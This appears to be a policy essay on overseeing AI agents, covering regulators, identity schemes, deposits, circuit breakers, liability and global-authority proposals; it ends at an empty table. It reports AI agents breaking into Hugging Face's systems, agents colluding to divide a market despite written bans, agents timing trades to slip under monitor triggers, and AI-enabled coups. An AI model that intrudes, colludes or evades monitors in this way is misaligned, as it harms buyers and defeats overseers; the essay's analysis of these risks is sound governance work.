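Unlike power lines, banks look for ways around rules, and AI agents can too. Much of the risk that supervisors missed before the 2008 financial crisis had built up where their rules didn't apply. Rules for AI should therefore cover an activity wherever it takes place, and supervisors should keep checking where it has moved. For instance, a rule for agents in large marketplaces would achieve little if the agents could make the same deals elsewhere.

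Emergency response also becomes harder when the attacker can adapt. The 1988 Morris worm used a fixed set of methods, so anyone who blocked them was safe. Azhar points out that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left information behind for later agents to use. If defenders block one route, such a group may just look for another. A shared place to report incidents is still valuable, perhaps more than in 1988, but a single fix is less likely to stop the attack.

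Cheap copying is the biggest obstacle to applying Ostrom's principles to AI agents. A fishing net in Mawelle cost about three times a household's annual income, yet the number of nets more than tripled in 33 years. An agent can cost almost nothing to copy, so a limit on the number of agents would be easy to get around. Valencia's irrigation rule is more promising because it ties water rights to land, which farmers can't copy. A shared database could similarly give each paying firm a fixed number of queries, however many agents the firm runs.

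Small penalties work only if people know who broke the rule. A farmer in Castellón who stole water paid a few pennies and had to face his neighbours again at the next irrigation turn. Such penalties would not deter an agent that can come back under a new name, unless they reach its owner.

Having users watch one another works for AI agents in some cases. If a supplier's agent delivers too little coffee, the buyer will notice and complain, just as a farmer would if a neighbor took too much water from a shared canal. But if an agent slows a shared database slightly for everyone, no single user has much reason to investigate, so somebody has to be paid to do it.

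Talking may not help AI agents cooperate as it helps people. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reports that people in experiments take less from a shared resource once they can talk to one another, even if nobody enforces what they agree. Wyse and colleagues tested language-model agents in a different game and found that they did worse with agreements in ordinary language than with none.

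The most important difference is whether people can recover from a failure and try again. The financial crisis, the blackout and the worm all did serious damage, but enough remained intact for people to investigate and change the rules. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom treats every policy as an experiment that may fail, which is sensible for a fishery or a coffee market. That approach helps much less with a failure that nobody can undo, such as the release of a deadly pathogen. Learning from failure also looks safer in the historical record than it is, because only survivors could write about what they learned.

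The N−1 rule works better here because it makes operators prepare for losses that haven't happened yet. But they can prepare only for losses they have thought of, and in 1988 hardly anyone had thought of a worm. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), the worm did no permanent damage, but small changes to the program could have made it far more harmful. For example, it could have erased the files on the computers it reached, and the emergency response team that came afterwards could not have restored them.

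## Can several limited authorities do the work of one?

Most of the bodies with some authority over AI agents in late 2026 have limited powers, as did the emergency team set up after the 1988 worm. Each can do part of an overseer's work of seeing, judging, stopping and repairing, usually within one territory.

### Who has power now

The European Union's AI Act reaches furthest across borders. It applies to companies based anywhere if they offer an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, or if people there use their system's output. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about general-purpose models, test them and take them off the EU market, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine their makers. For other AI systems, the Act's strictest duties apply only to those it classes as high-risk. In June 2026, EU governments postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending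 on the system.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly because its drafters assumed that a system has clear limits when a company releases it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version, with a second agent as its "CEO", did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An inspector who had tested it only at Anthropic would have had little warning of these failures.

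The Act also classifies systems by their intended use, such as education or the administration of justice, so the high-risk duties would not normally apply to an agent that buys coffee. If they did apply, national authorities would supervise the agent while the AI Office supervised the model inside it, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect this split to delay action. If something went wrong, the companies that built the model, built the agent and deployed it would each know only part of what happened.

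In the United States, the federal government relies largely on AI companies to oversee themselves. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial markets regulator.

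A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, the same month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. China has required companies to register many public chatbots since 2023 and can shut them down, but only within its borders.

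International bodies mostly study and advise. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU founded a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. Its members have tested AI agents together for weaknesses such as leaking private data, but they can't order a company to change anything. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts and a yearly meeting of governments on AI, neither of which can make binding rules.

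| Authority | See across borders | Judge | Stop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for models and systems offered or used in the EU | Yes, but mainly one model or system at a time | Only in the EU | Can order fixes and impose fines; victims need a court |
| California | Partly, through reports from large developers | Mostly relies on developers' own safety plans | No general power to halt agents | Penalties only |
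| White House commitment | No | Left to company boards | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Where companies give access | Yes, as advice | No | No |
| UN panel and dialogue | Published evidence | Yes, as advice | No | No |

The limited authorities are weakest at stopping agents. Several could learn that agents were spreading a fault around the world, but none could order a halt outside its own territory.

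### An emergency without a procedure

In December 2026, companies and governments faced a shared danger and largely improvised their response. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026).

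On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to *post-quantum* cryptography, a newer set of methods that rely on different mathematics (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed a faster switch the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery a day later. The agency had learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels, and it referred questions about who had made it to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption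 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The companies looked for the danger, found it and told someone who could act. Outsiders had much less chance to judge the response, because neither the companies nor the government named the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, to replace the NSA as the government's voice on the matter. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so when it learns of a weakness, it may have reasons for secrecy that a bank's customers don't share.

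It is less clear who stopped what. The two companies say they restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography work, and that the NSA might require security clearances and a first look at findings. The NSA then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Soghoian thinks stopping such research at AI companies would be unwise and wouldn't work.

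Nobody can repair the internet's cryptography centrally, so each operator has to replace its own. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. This is a fairly good result for an improvised response, but the conditions were favourable. Both discoverers were large companies in the same country, they were willing to report what they found, and there was still time to act. Since two teams found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and it might sell its findings or tell only its own government.

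### Dividing the powers

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people need a single sovereign to keep order. Baronchelli expects AI agents to end up under several sovereigns, with a few platforms each governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather copy markets, where different institutions hold different powers. For example, a stock exchange can pause trading, a regulator can investigate, and a court can award damages.

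He judges such an arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to correct the outcome. The family above the coffee shop probably can, because a local council can restrict deliveries at night no matter whose agents arranged them. A job applicant whom 20 firms reject because their agents run on similar models would find this harder. Each firm can defend its own decision, and none is responsible for the pattern.

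Several authorities may also catch more mistakes than one, depending on how they combine their decisions. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of dangerous faults and wrongly call for a halt on 1% of days, and their errors are independent.

| Who can order a halt | Dangerous faults missed | Days with a wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 3% |
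| Any two of three together | 10.4% | 0.03% |

For a danger that could kill people, the second rule is better. For ordinary trade, a wrongful halt every month or so might do more harm than the faults. The figures also depend on mistakes being independent, but Bisconti and colleagues warn that AI supervisors can share biases with one another and with the agents they watch. They therefore recommend varied sources of evidence and a clear separation of authority between supervisors.

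In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes. The rules of the market where AI agents trade would limit what the agents can do and charge them for harm to others. Before entering the market, each agent would have to meet safety standards, such as resisting manipulation and letting authorised people stop it. Independent overseers, helped by software, would monitor the market and intervene when necessary. Outside the market, courts, insurers and regulators would hold the agents' owners responsible.

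Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the charges with a shared database. An agent would pay a high fee if 95% of the text it adds duplicates existing entries, because this makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, while an agent that adds new and verifiable facts would pay little. But somebody has to decide what counts as useful, and duplicates are sometimes worth having. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so the cheapest agents might be the least safe. They hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, which is plausible when the buyer bears the risk but much less so when other people do.

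*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper from the same group, examines the boundary around such markets. It defines a *sandbox economy* as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. People can build one deliberately, or it can emerge by accident. It is *permeable* to the extent that events inside it affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. Without a change of course, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast accidental economy with few barriers, through which a sudden crash could spread.

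One possible barrier is a separate currency. Suppose two people's agents want the same holiday flat for the same week. One agent gives way in return for some of this currency, and later spends it on a request its owner cares about more. Limits on exchanging the currency for ordinary money would slow the spread of a crash. The barrier can't be complete, because the agents' trades affect who actually stays in the flat. No single party controls how permeable the barrier is, either. A marketplace that refused ordinary money while its rivals accepted it would probably lose its customers.

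### Tying an agent to an owner

Most of these proposals depend on knowing who owns each agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose an identity scheme in which each agent signs its messages with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against the matching public key in a directory, which links that key to a person or company with a verified legal identity. If the agent creates a helper, it can sign the helper's key so that others can trace the helper's actions to the same owner.

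A marketplace, a card network or several competing companies could run the directory, much as competing issuers supply certificates for websites. Checking an owner's identity takes about as much effort as opening a bank account. It also reduces the owner's privacy, though the directory could limit this by revealing names only to a court or an authorised investigator.

Shops may find it hard to insist on registration while many agents remain unregistered. Suppose an honest agent's visit earns a shop £10 and a fraudulent one costs it £300. If 2% of unregistered agents are fraudulent, they earn the shop £3.80 a visit on average, so it keeps serving them. If only 0.1% of registered agents are fraudulent, they earn it £9.69. Turning unregistered agents away therefore pays only if at least 39% of them register and come back. Few will do so if another shop accepts them unregistered. A card network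 could change this by requiring registration for every purchase, because agents couldn't avoid the requirement by switching to another shop that takes the same cards.

### Making a good name expensive to fake

A registered owner can still cheat, and may be a company with no assets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents leave a deposit, or *stake*, before taking on important work. If an independent check finds that the agent was malicious or negligent, the deposit goes to the victim or to an insurance fund. According to *Institutional AI*, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, such a penalty works only if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it is at least as large as the gain from misbehaving. If cheating earns £500 and checks catch one cheat in four, the deposit must be at least £2,000.

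A deposit of £2,000 per agent is a much smaller burden for honest owners than for people who create fake identities. At an interest rate of 5%, a café with one agent gives up £100 a year in interest, while someone who wanted to pose as 50 cafés would have to put up £100,000 and could lose it all. The market should also count an owner's agents together when it calculates a reputation, as with votes in a registry. The operator would have to pay for investigations and appeals, since a mistaken finding would cost an honest café £2,000.

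A buyer who deals only with agents that have posted a deposit is better protected, even if the rest of the market ignores the scheme. But agents that refuse can still trade with less careful buyers, so the harm may move to those buyers instead of disappearing.

### Watching together without showing everything

Pooled monitoring needs wider participation, but firms have good reasons to keep their data private. Cryptography can help them contribute data without revealing it. Suppose one café paid £204 for coffee and another paid £198. They agree on a secret random number, say 57. The first adds it and reports £261, while the second subtracts it and reports £141. Neither report reveals a price, but together they add up to the true total of £402. With many cafés and a different secret number for each pair, a statistics office or trade association could calculate the average without seeing what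 anyone paid. This takes little computing, but the cafés still have to agree on what to measure and trust one another not to lie.

Refusals are especially damaging when the cafés that refuse are more likely to have the problem the scheme is trying to detect. In the earlier example of 1,000 cafés whose prices vary by about £10, imagine that half use a faulty pricing tool that adds £2 to what they pay. In a random sample of 500, the average rises by £1, or 2.2 standard errors. But careful owners may be more likely to join the scheme and less likely to use the tool. If only 10% of the 500 who join use it, the average rises by 20p, or 0.45 standard errors, which is within normal weekly variation. The scheme would need 12,500 members like these to give as strong a warning as 500 random ones.

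Agents may also learn to avoid detection. An agent that knows a monitor investigates bursts of more than 1,000 trades can stop at 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to keep their exact triggers secret and change them. That makes evasion harder, but it also makes it harder for honest owners to obey the rules or show that an overseer applied them unfairly. Independent auditors with access to the triggers could check whether overseers apply them fairly without making them public.

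### Pausing and undoing

For emergencies, Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels. Software would monitor the market for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. It could first slow or charge the agents involved, then pause one part of the market, and in the worst case halt everything except essential services. People would investigate before the market fully reopened. The platforms would run these controls, and their main cost would be lost business, including from false alarms.

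Pausing most platforms may not be enough to stop a spreading fault. Suppose each affected agent passes the fault to three others, and this number falls in proportion to total activity. If platforms with 80% of the activity pause and their agents stay idle, the number falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. But if more than a sixth of the paused activity moves to the platforms that stayed open, the number rises above 1 and the outbreak grows again. A shared breaker therefore has to stop agents from moving, perhaps by pausing their identities or payments as well as the platforms.

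Undoing a deal, or *rollback*, works best when it is planned in advance. A payment service could hold the buyer's money for 24 hours and release it only if nobody reports a fault. In a market with £1 million of sales an hour, the service would be holding £24 million at any time. At 5% interest, that costs £1.2 million a year, or about 14p for every £1,000 of sales. This is a small cost for most purchases, but the delay might be a problem for sellers who need to be paid the same day.

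Each further deal makes rollback harder. If the buyer has resold the coffee to a firm outside the scheme, the payment service can return the buyer's money but not the supplier's coffee, so someone has to bear the loss.

### Making someone pay

Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm that no monitor is looking for. Franklin and Rachman note in *Q&A* (2026) that laws deal with individuals or organisations and not with swarms, which makes liability an awkward fit for agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm responsible without deciding which employee was to blame. But a group of agents from different owners has no single firm behind it. A court could let the victim claim the whole loss from any of the owners and leave them to divide it among themselves. Each owner would then have a strong reason to check whom its agents work with.

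From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defect doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. This doesn't help the coffee buyer, because only individuals, not businesses, can claim compensation under the directive.

Liability also has little effect on an owner who can't pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of damage, and a safeguard that costs £5,000 reduces the chance to 0.2%. A rich firm saves £8,000 in expected damages, so it buys the safeguard. A firm with £100,000 can't lose more than that, so it would save £800 and doesn't buy it. The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this *judgment-proof problem* in 1986. If the law makes the small firm insure against the full damage, installing the safeguard cuts a fair premium from £10,000 to £2,000, so the safeguard is worth buying.

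Insurers would run this scheme, and owners would pay for it through premiums that also cover inspections and the insurers' profits. Insurers would see claims from many firms, which is a useful form of monitoring. But they need failures to be mostly independent. An insurer with 1,000 clients like the firm without a safeguard expects ten claims a year and would hardly ever get more than 20. A fault in a model they all use could bring 1,000 claims on one day, totalling £1 billion. Insurers would probably exclude such disasters from their policies or ask governments to cover them. If insurance is voluntary, the owners with the least to lose will be the least likely to buy it.

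### What rules do to groups of agents

Experiments suggest that some groups of agents need better information, while others need a penalty. *GovSim*, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, had five language-model agents share resources such as a lake with up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents caught fish and talked, and then the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit. The agents could each take 10 tonnes every month without running out, but the fishery collapsed if less than 5 tonnes remained. The best of 15 models sustained its resources for the full 12 months in less than 54% of runs.

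The agents did better when the researchers told them how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock, even though nobody punished overfishing. So they seem to have failed partly because they didn't work out the long-term effects of their choices. Models from late 2026 would probably find that calculation easy.

*Institutional AI* tested ways to keep AI agents from profiting at buyers' expense. Two agents ran competing firms that made the same two products, and they could raise their profits by dividing the market so that each firm concentrated on one product. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model or different ones. The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion, the second put a written ban in the agents' instructions, and the third had published rules and software that enforced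 them.

The enforcement software checked the quantities each firm produced for signs of a divided market. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend it from the market. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits that reduced later fines.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
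| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion for every pair of models. Agents still broke the rules after reading them, and the software imposed 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

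The software punished firms for concentrating on one product, and the experiment's collusion score measured much the same thing, so two firms could keep prices high and still get a good score by each making less of both products. Lower profits suggest that buyers may have gained, but the fines also reduced profits. The result is good evidence that penalties change what agents do, but weaker evidence that buyers were better off.

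The enforcer also had advantages that real authorities lack. It saw every sale, knew both firms and could fine either one immediately, and neither firm could leave for another market. A marketplace operator might have nearly the same advantages on its own platform. The experiment doesn't show whether several authorities could do what the enforcer did when agents can move between them.

### Those who stay outside

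Careful firms are the most likely to join a voluntary scheme, and careless or hostile ones have the most reason to avoid it. This is a serious objection to all the proposals above, but members can put pressure on outsiders by refusing to trade with them. Suppose a firm would make a profit of £20 on its sales without safeguards and £10 with them. If it stays outside, it avoids the expense of safeguards but loses every sale to a member. It does better by joining once members account for more than half of its sales. Below that point, members are tempted to leave.

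The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used this kind of pressure. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and later paid poorer countries to switch to alternatives. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it, though there was no world government to force them. AI agents are harder to keep out than these chemicals, because they can cross a border in a fraction of a second and don't have to disclose where they came from.

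Limited authorities have the best chance where outsiders need something that only a few parties supply. An agent that commits fraud eventually has to move money, so banks and card networks can act against its owner even if the owner hasn't agreed to any authority's rules. Companies that rent out computing power or access to models can refuse customers who don't identify themselves. Governments can require these checks within their borders, but this gives some foreign firms a reason to advertise that they don't check customers' identities.

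Reid and colleagues find that no existing actor is responsible for some risks, and that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close all the gaps. Missing a few outsiders is tolerable if they can only overcharge customers, but much worse if any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home to help make a pathogen doesn't need a marketplace, registry or insurer, but would probably still have to order DNA. The companies in an international consortium that screens such orders have, by its own estimate, about 80% of the world's capacity to make genes, which leaves more than enough capacity outside the consortium to fill one order.

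## Would a single global overseer be safer?

One unscreened DNA order could be enough to start a pandemic, even if every other supplier is careful. Dangers like this are the strongest reason to want a global overseer, because they become more likely as more people gain the power to cause them.

Suppose n operators can each cause an irreversible disaster, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and there are 1,000 operators, that chance is 63%. The world would then have a 14% chance of getting through two years without a disaster, even though each operator would go 1,000 years on average before causing one.

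| Assumptions | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent operators, each with a 0.1% chance | 63% |
| Every operator's chance is 1% in one year out of ten, and zero in the others | 10% |
| Defences stop 90% of the disasters | 9.5% |
| Defences stop 99% of the disasters | 1% |
| Only ten of the 1,000 operators can cause such harm | 1% |

If each operator's average chance of causing a disaster stays the same, correlation between operators lowers the risk of at least one disaster, because disasters cluster in a few bad years and several are no worse than one. This doesn't justify a monoculture, because a shared fault can also raise every operator's chance of causing a disaster.

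Good defences help a great deal, but a 1% risk of disaster each year still adds up to a 63% risk over a century. If ten times as many people gain dangerous abilities, defences must make each person a tenth as likely to cause a disaster to keep the total risk the same.

A global overseer could itself cause irreversible harm, such as permanent tyranny. Suppose it prevented every disaster in the table but had a 5% chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove. Accepting it would make sense if the risk without it were 63%, but not if that risk were 1%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so much of the disagreement is about which row of the table is closest to the truth.

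### The case for one decision-maker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* to mean a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the most important features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a very powerful AI could all be singletons, and so could a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A singleton needn't interfere much in daily life, but it could stop an arms race, or the kind of competition that drives Critch's production web, because no rival could gain by continuing to compete.

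In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

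Bostrom hypothesizes that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless the world changes in two ways. States would need to be able to stop almost any individual from committing a grave crime, and the world would need a reliable way to make states cooperate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people, would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment, so the police would have to catch them beforehand. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. If even one state refused to adopt this system, plotters could work there.

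"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is often misread as recommending global surveillance and world government. Bostrom leaves open whether there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't. He also says that he deliberately left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world government. His most practical point is that we could need protection within days of discovering a black ball, while a working system of surveillance or global cooperation takes years to build.

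### Obedient AI in many hands

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar worry to AI. It supposes that developers learn to make highly capable AI that reliably follows its owner's orders, and that such systems spread. Each system can improve itself, so any owner can order theirs to hide, become more intelligent, build a robot workforce and strike before anyone else does. If the first to attack usually wins, every owner has a reason to fear the others. Decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner may well strike first.

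The essay considers whether a few owners of such systems, if they had similar values, might act together to stop the systems from spreading. It also notes that countries have so far survived a nuclear standoff, though only nine have nuclear weapons. It concludes that a handful of governments with such systems might coexist for a while, but not indefinitely, and expresses hope that the first groups to build them will declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits.

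One reader objected that the argument is in tension with itself. If a single owner could defeat everyone by surprise, the first responsible group could use the same advantage to prevent the danger, so prevention can't be so difficult. The response was that prevention might be possible but bloody, so responsible people might put it off for too long.

The argument holds only if an attack takes few resources, is easy to hide and is stronger than the defence. But a secret robot factory needs machinery, power and raw materials, and its owner's rivals would have capable AI looking for it. If they usually found such factories in time, a world with many owners could be fairly stable.

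### What the treaties would create

The most detailed proposal for a global authority over AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until they can do so safely, which might take decades. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

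Countries that joined the treaty would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors could visit. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the director of a technical body, and either country could veto that body's decisions. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could start with sanctions and escalate to disrupting the project.

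The draft also bans research into more capable AI, though Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea. Each year, better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in just over four years, and a cluster of 16 chips could train it in about a week without anyone's approval. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check such a ban, but does not settle which research the ban should cover.

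This authority would control how capable agents became, which is easier to inspect than what billions of them do. It would not oversee the AI ecosystem as a whole. People could keep using existing models, and agents could still misunderstand each other in routine transactions. But Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must also control how people use it, which would be far more invasive. They wrote in 2025, so limits on training may already be less adequate than they thought.

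*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers an international monopoly, in which advanced AI development would take place only under joint control. This would need less intrusive monitoring than checking many separate projects, but might erode national sovereignty. In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would own or control all dangerous activities. The plan failed after the Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working. The paper finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

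The politics of 2026 were not much more promising. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Two days later, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes the speech and also reports a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents.

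Terminology is also a difficulty, because a US executive order now defines "super intelligence" as the same technologies as artificial intelligence (Bello, 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*). A treaty that used this definition to ban superintelligence would also ban ordinary AI such as spam filters.

### What a central authority can't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. In his example, when a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and people everywhere use less, though hardly any of them know why. A café owner, for instance, may know that her regulars would pay more for their coffee but wouldn't accept a different one. An overseer that decided which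 agents could buy which beans would have to find this out for millions of cafés.

An AI overseer could collect far more data than any planner could in 1945, but some of the knowledge it would need doesn't exist until someone has to make a choice. A business owner, for example, may not know how much extra she would pay for beans until the price goes up. Agents would also have reason to mislead an overseer that used their reports to decide how many beans each one gets.

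Hayek argued against economic planning, but he accepted that a state should enforce general rules. An inspector can stop someone from making smallpox without the dispersed knowledge that a planner would need. Dispersed knowledge is therefore a strong objection to an overseer that manages the economy, but a weak one to an authority that forbids a few clearly defined acts.

### Mistakes and coups

A single authority can also make the same mistake everywhere. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 babies worldwide. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. A world regulator would have either protected every country or exposed them all, depending on whether it was as cautious as Kelsey.

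Bostrom accepts in his paper on singletons that bad rule by a single global overseer would be hard to correct. When one state adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, other states can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere that does better. None of this is possible if a singleton goes bad, and better surveillance might make its rule permanent. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce the danger by keeping different societies within it, though a bad one would have no reason to do so.

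People also disagree about what an overseer should aim for. Suppose the world has two equally large regions, and 90% of people in one want strict limits on personal agents, but only 30% in the other do. A single rule chosen by majority would be strict and satisfy 60% of people. If each region made its own rule, 80% would get what they wanted. But if a disaster in the lenient region would kill people in both, the strict region has good reason to object to the lenient region's rule.

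The most worrying possibility is that somebody seizes the overseer's power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry, like Kulveit and colleagues, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. They warn that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, that developers could build secret loyalties into systems others rely on, and that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI. An overseer that could watch and stop every agent would need very capable AI, which would also be well suited to staging a coup.

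Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This is a good answer if superintelligence is coming soon and would make its owner unbeatable, but it is less convincing if the alternative is many roughly equal systems that hold one another in check.

### Protection without a ruler

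Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers a different remedy in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up work on technologies that make defence easier without giving anyone power over others, such as more secure software, or air filters and early detection for pandemics. People who are hard to attack have less need of a protector strong enough to oppress them. He points to Switzerland as a model, because its mountains discourage invaders and power there is unusually dispersed.

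Under the formula, two independent layers of defence that each stopped 90% of disasters would cut the yearly risk from 63% to 1%, and neither would have to identify the attacker. Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, took a similar view at the Security Council two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and called for open-source tools that spread control more widely.

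Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will always keep up. Someone may invent a weapon that is cheap to use and too hard to defend against, and a biological one is the obvious candidate. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a time. Air filters, for example, only help once people have installed them. Open-source tools also give attackers what they need, so spreading control can raise n in the formula while lowering p.

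### Total, weakest link and best effort

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual efforts combine to protect a group. Sometimes only their total matters. Sometimes the weakest effort decides the result, as on a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own land and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Sometimes only the best effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

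A shared database is a case where the total number of queries matters. Suppose 1,000 firms make 60 queries an hour each, but the database works well only up to 50,000 an hour, so the firms need to cut back to an average of 50 each. If ten refuse, the other 990 can still keep the total within the limit by making about 49.9 each, so whoever limits or charges for use can tolerate a few refusals.

Screening DNA orders is only as effective as the least careful supplier. Suppose 99 of 100 suppliers catch 99% of dangerous orders and the last one checks nothing. A customer who can try them all will get the order filled. Improving the careful suppliers to 99.9% would make nobody safer, but persuading the last one to start screening would make a large difference. Hirshleifer noted that people in this position have good reason to do their part, since nobody can rely on someone else's extra effort to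 protect them. An authority is needed for those who can't afford to do their part, don't care about the harm or want it to happen.

When everyone uses the same software, one successful fix for a flaw is enough for all of them. Suppose a fix costs £10 million and would save each of 50 countries £3 million. It is worth £150 million in total, but no country would pay for it alone. Any four could fund it at a profit and give it to the rest. If success is uncertain, several attempts are better than one. If ten teams work independently and each has a 20% chance of finding a fix, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. An overseer that chose a single approach for everyone would lose this advantage.

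| What decides the outcome | Examples | If one party refuses | Oversight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
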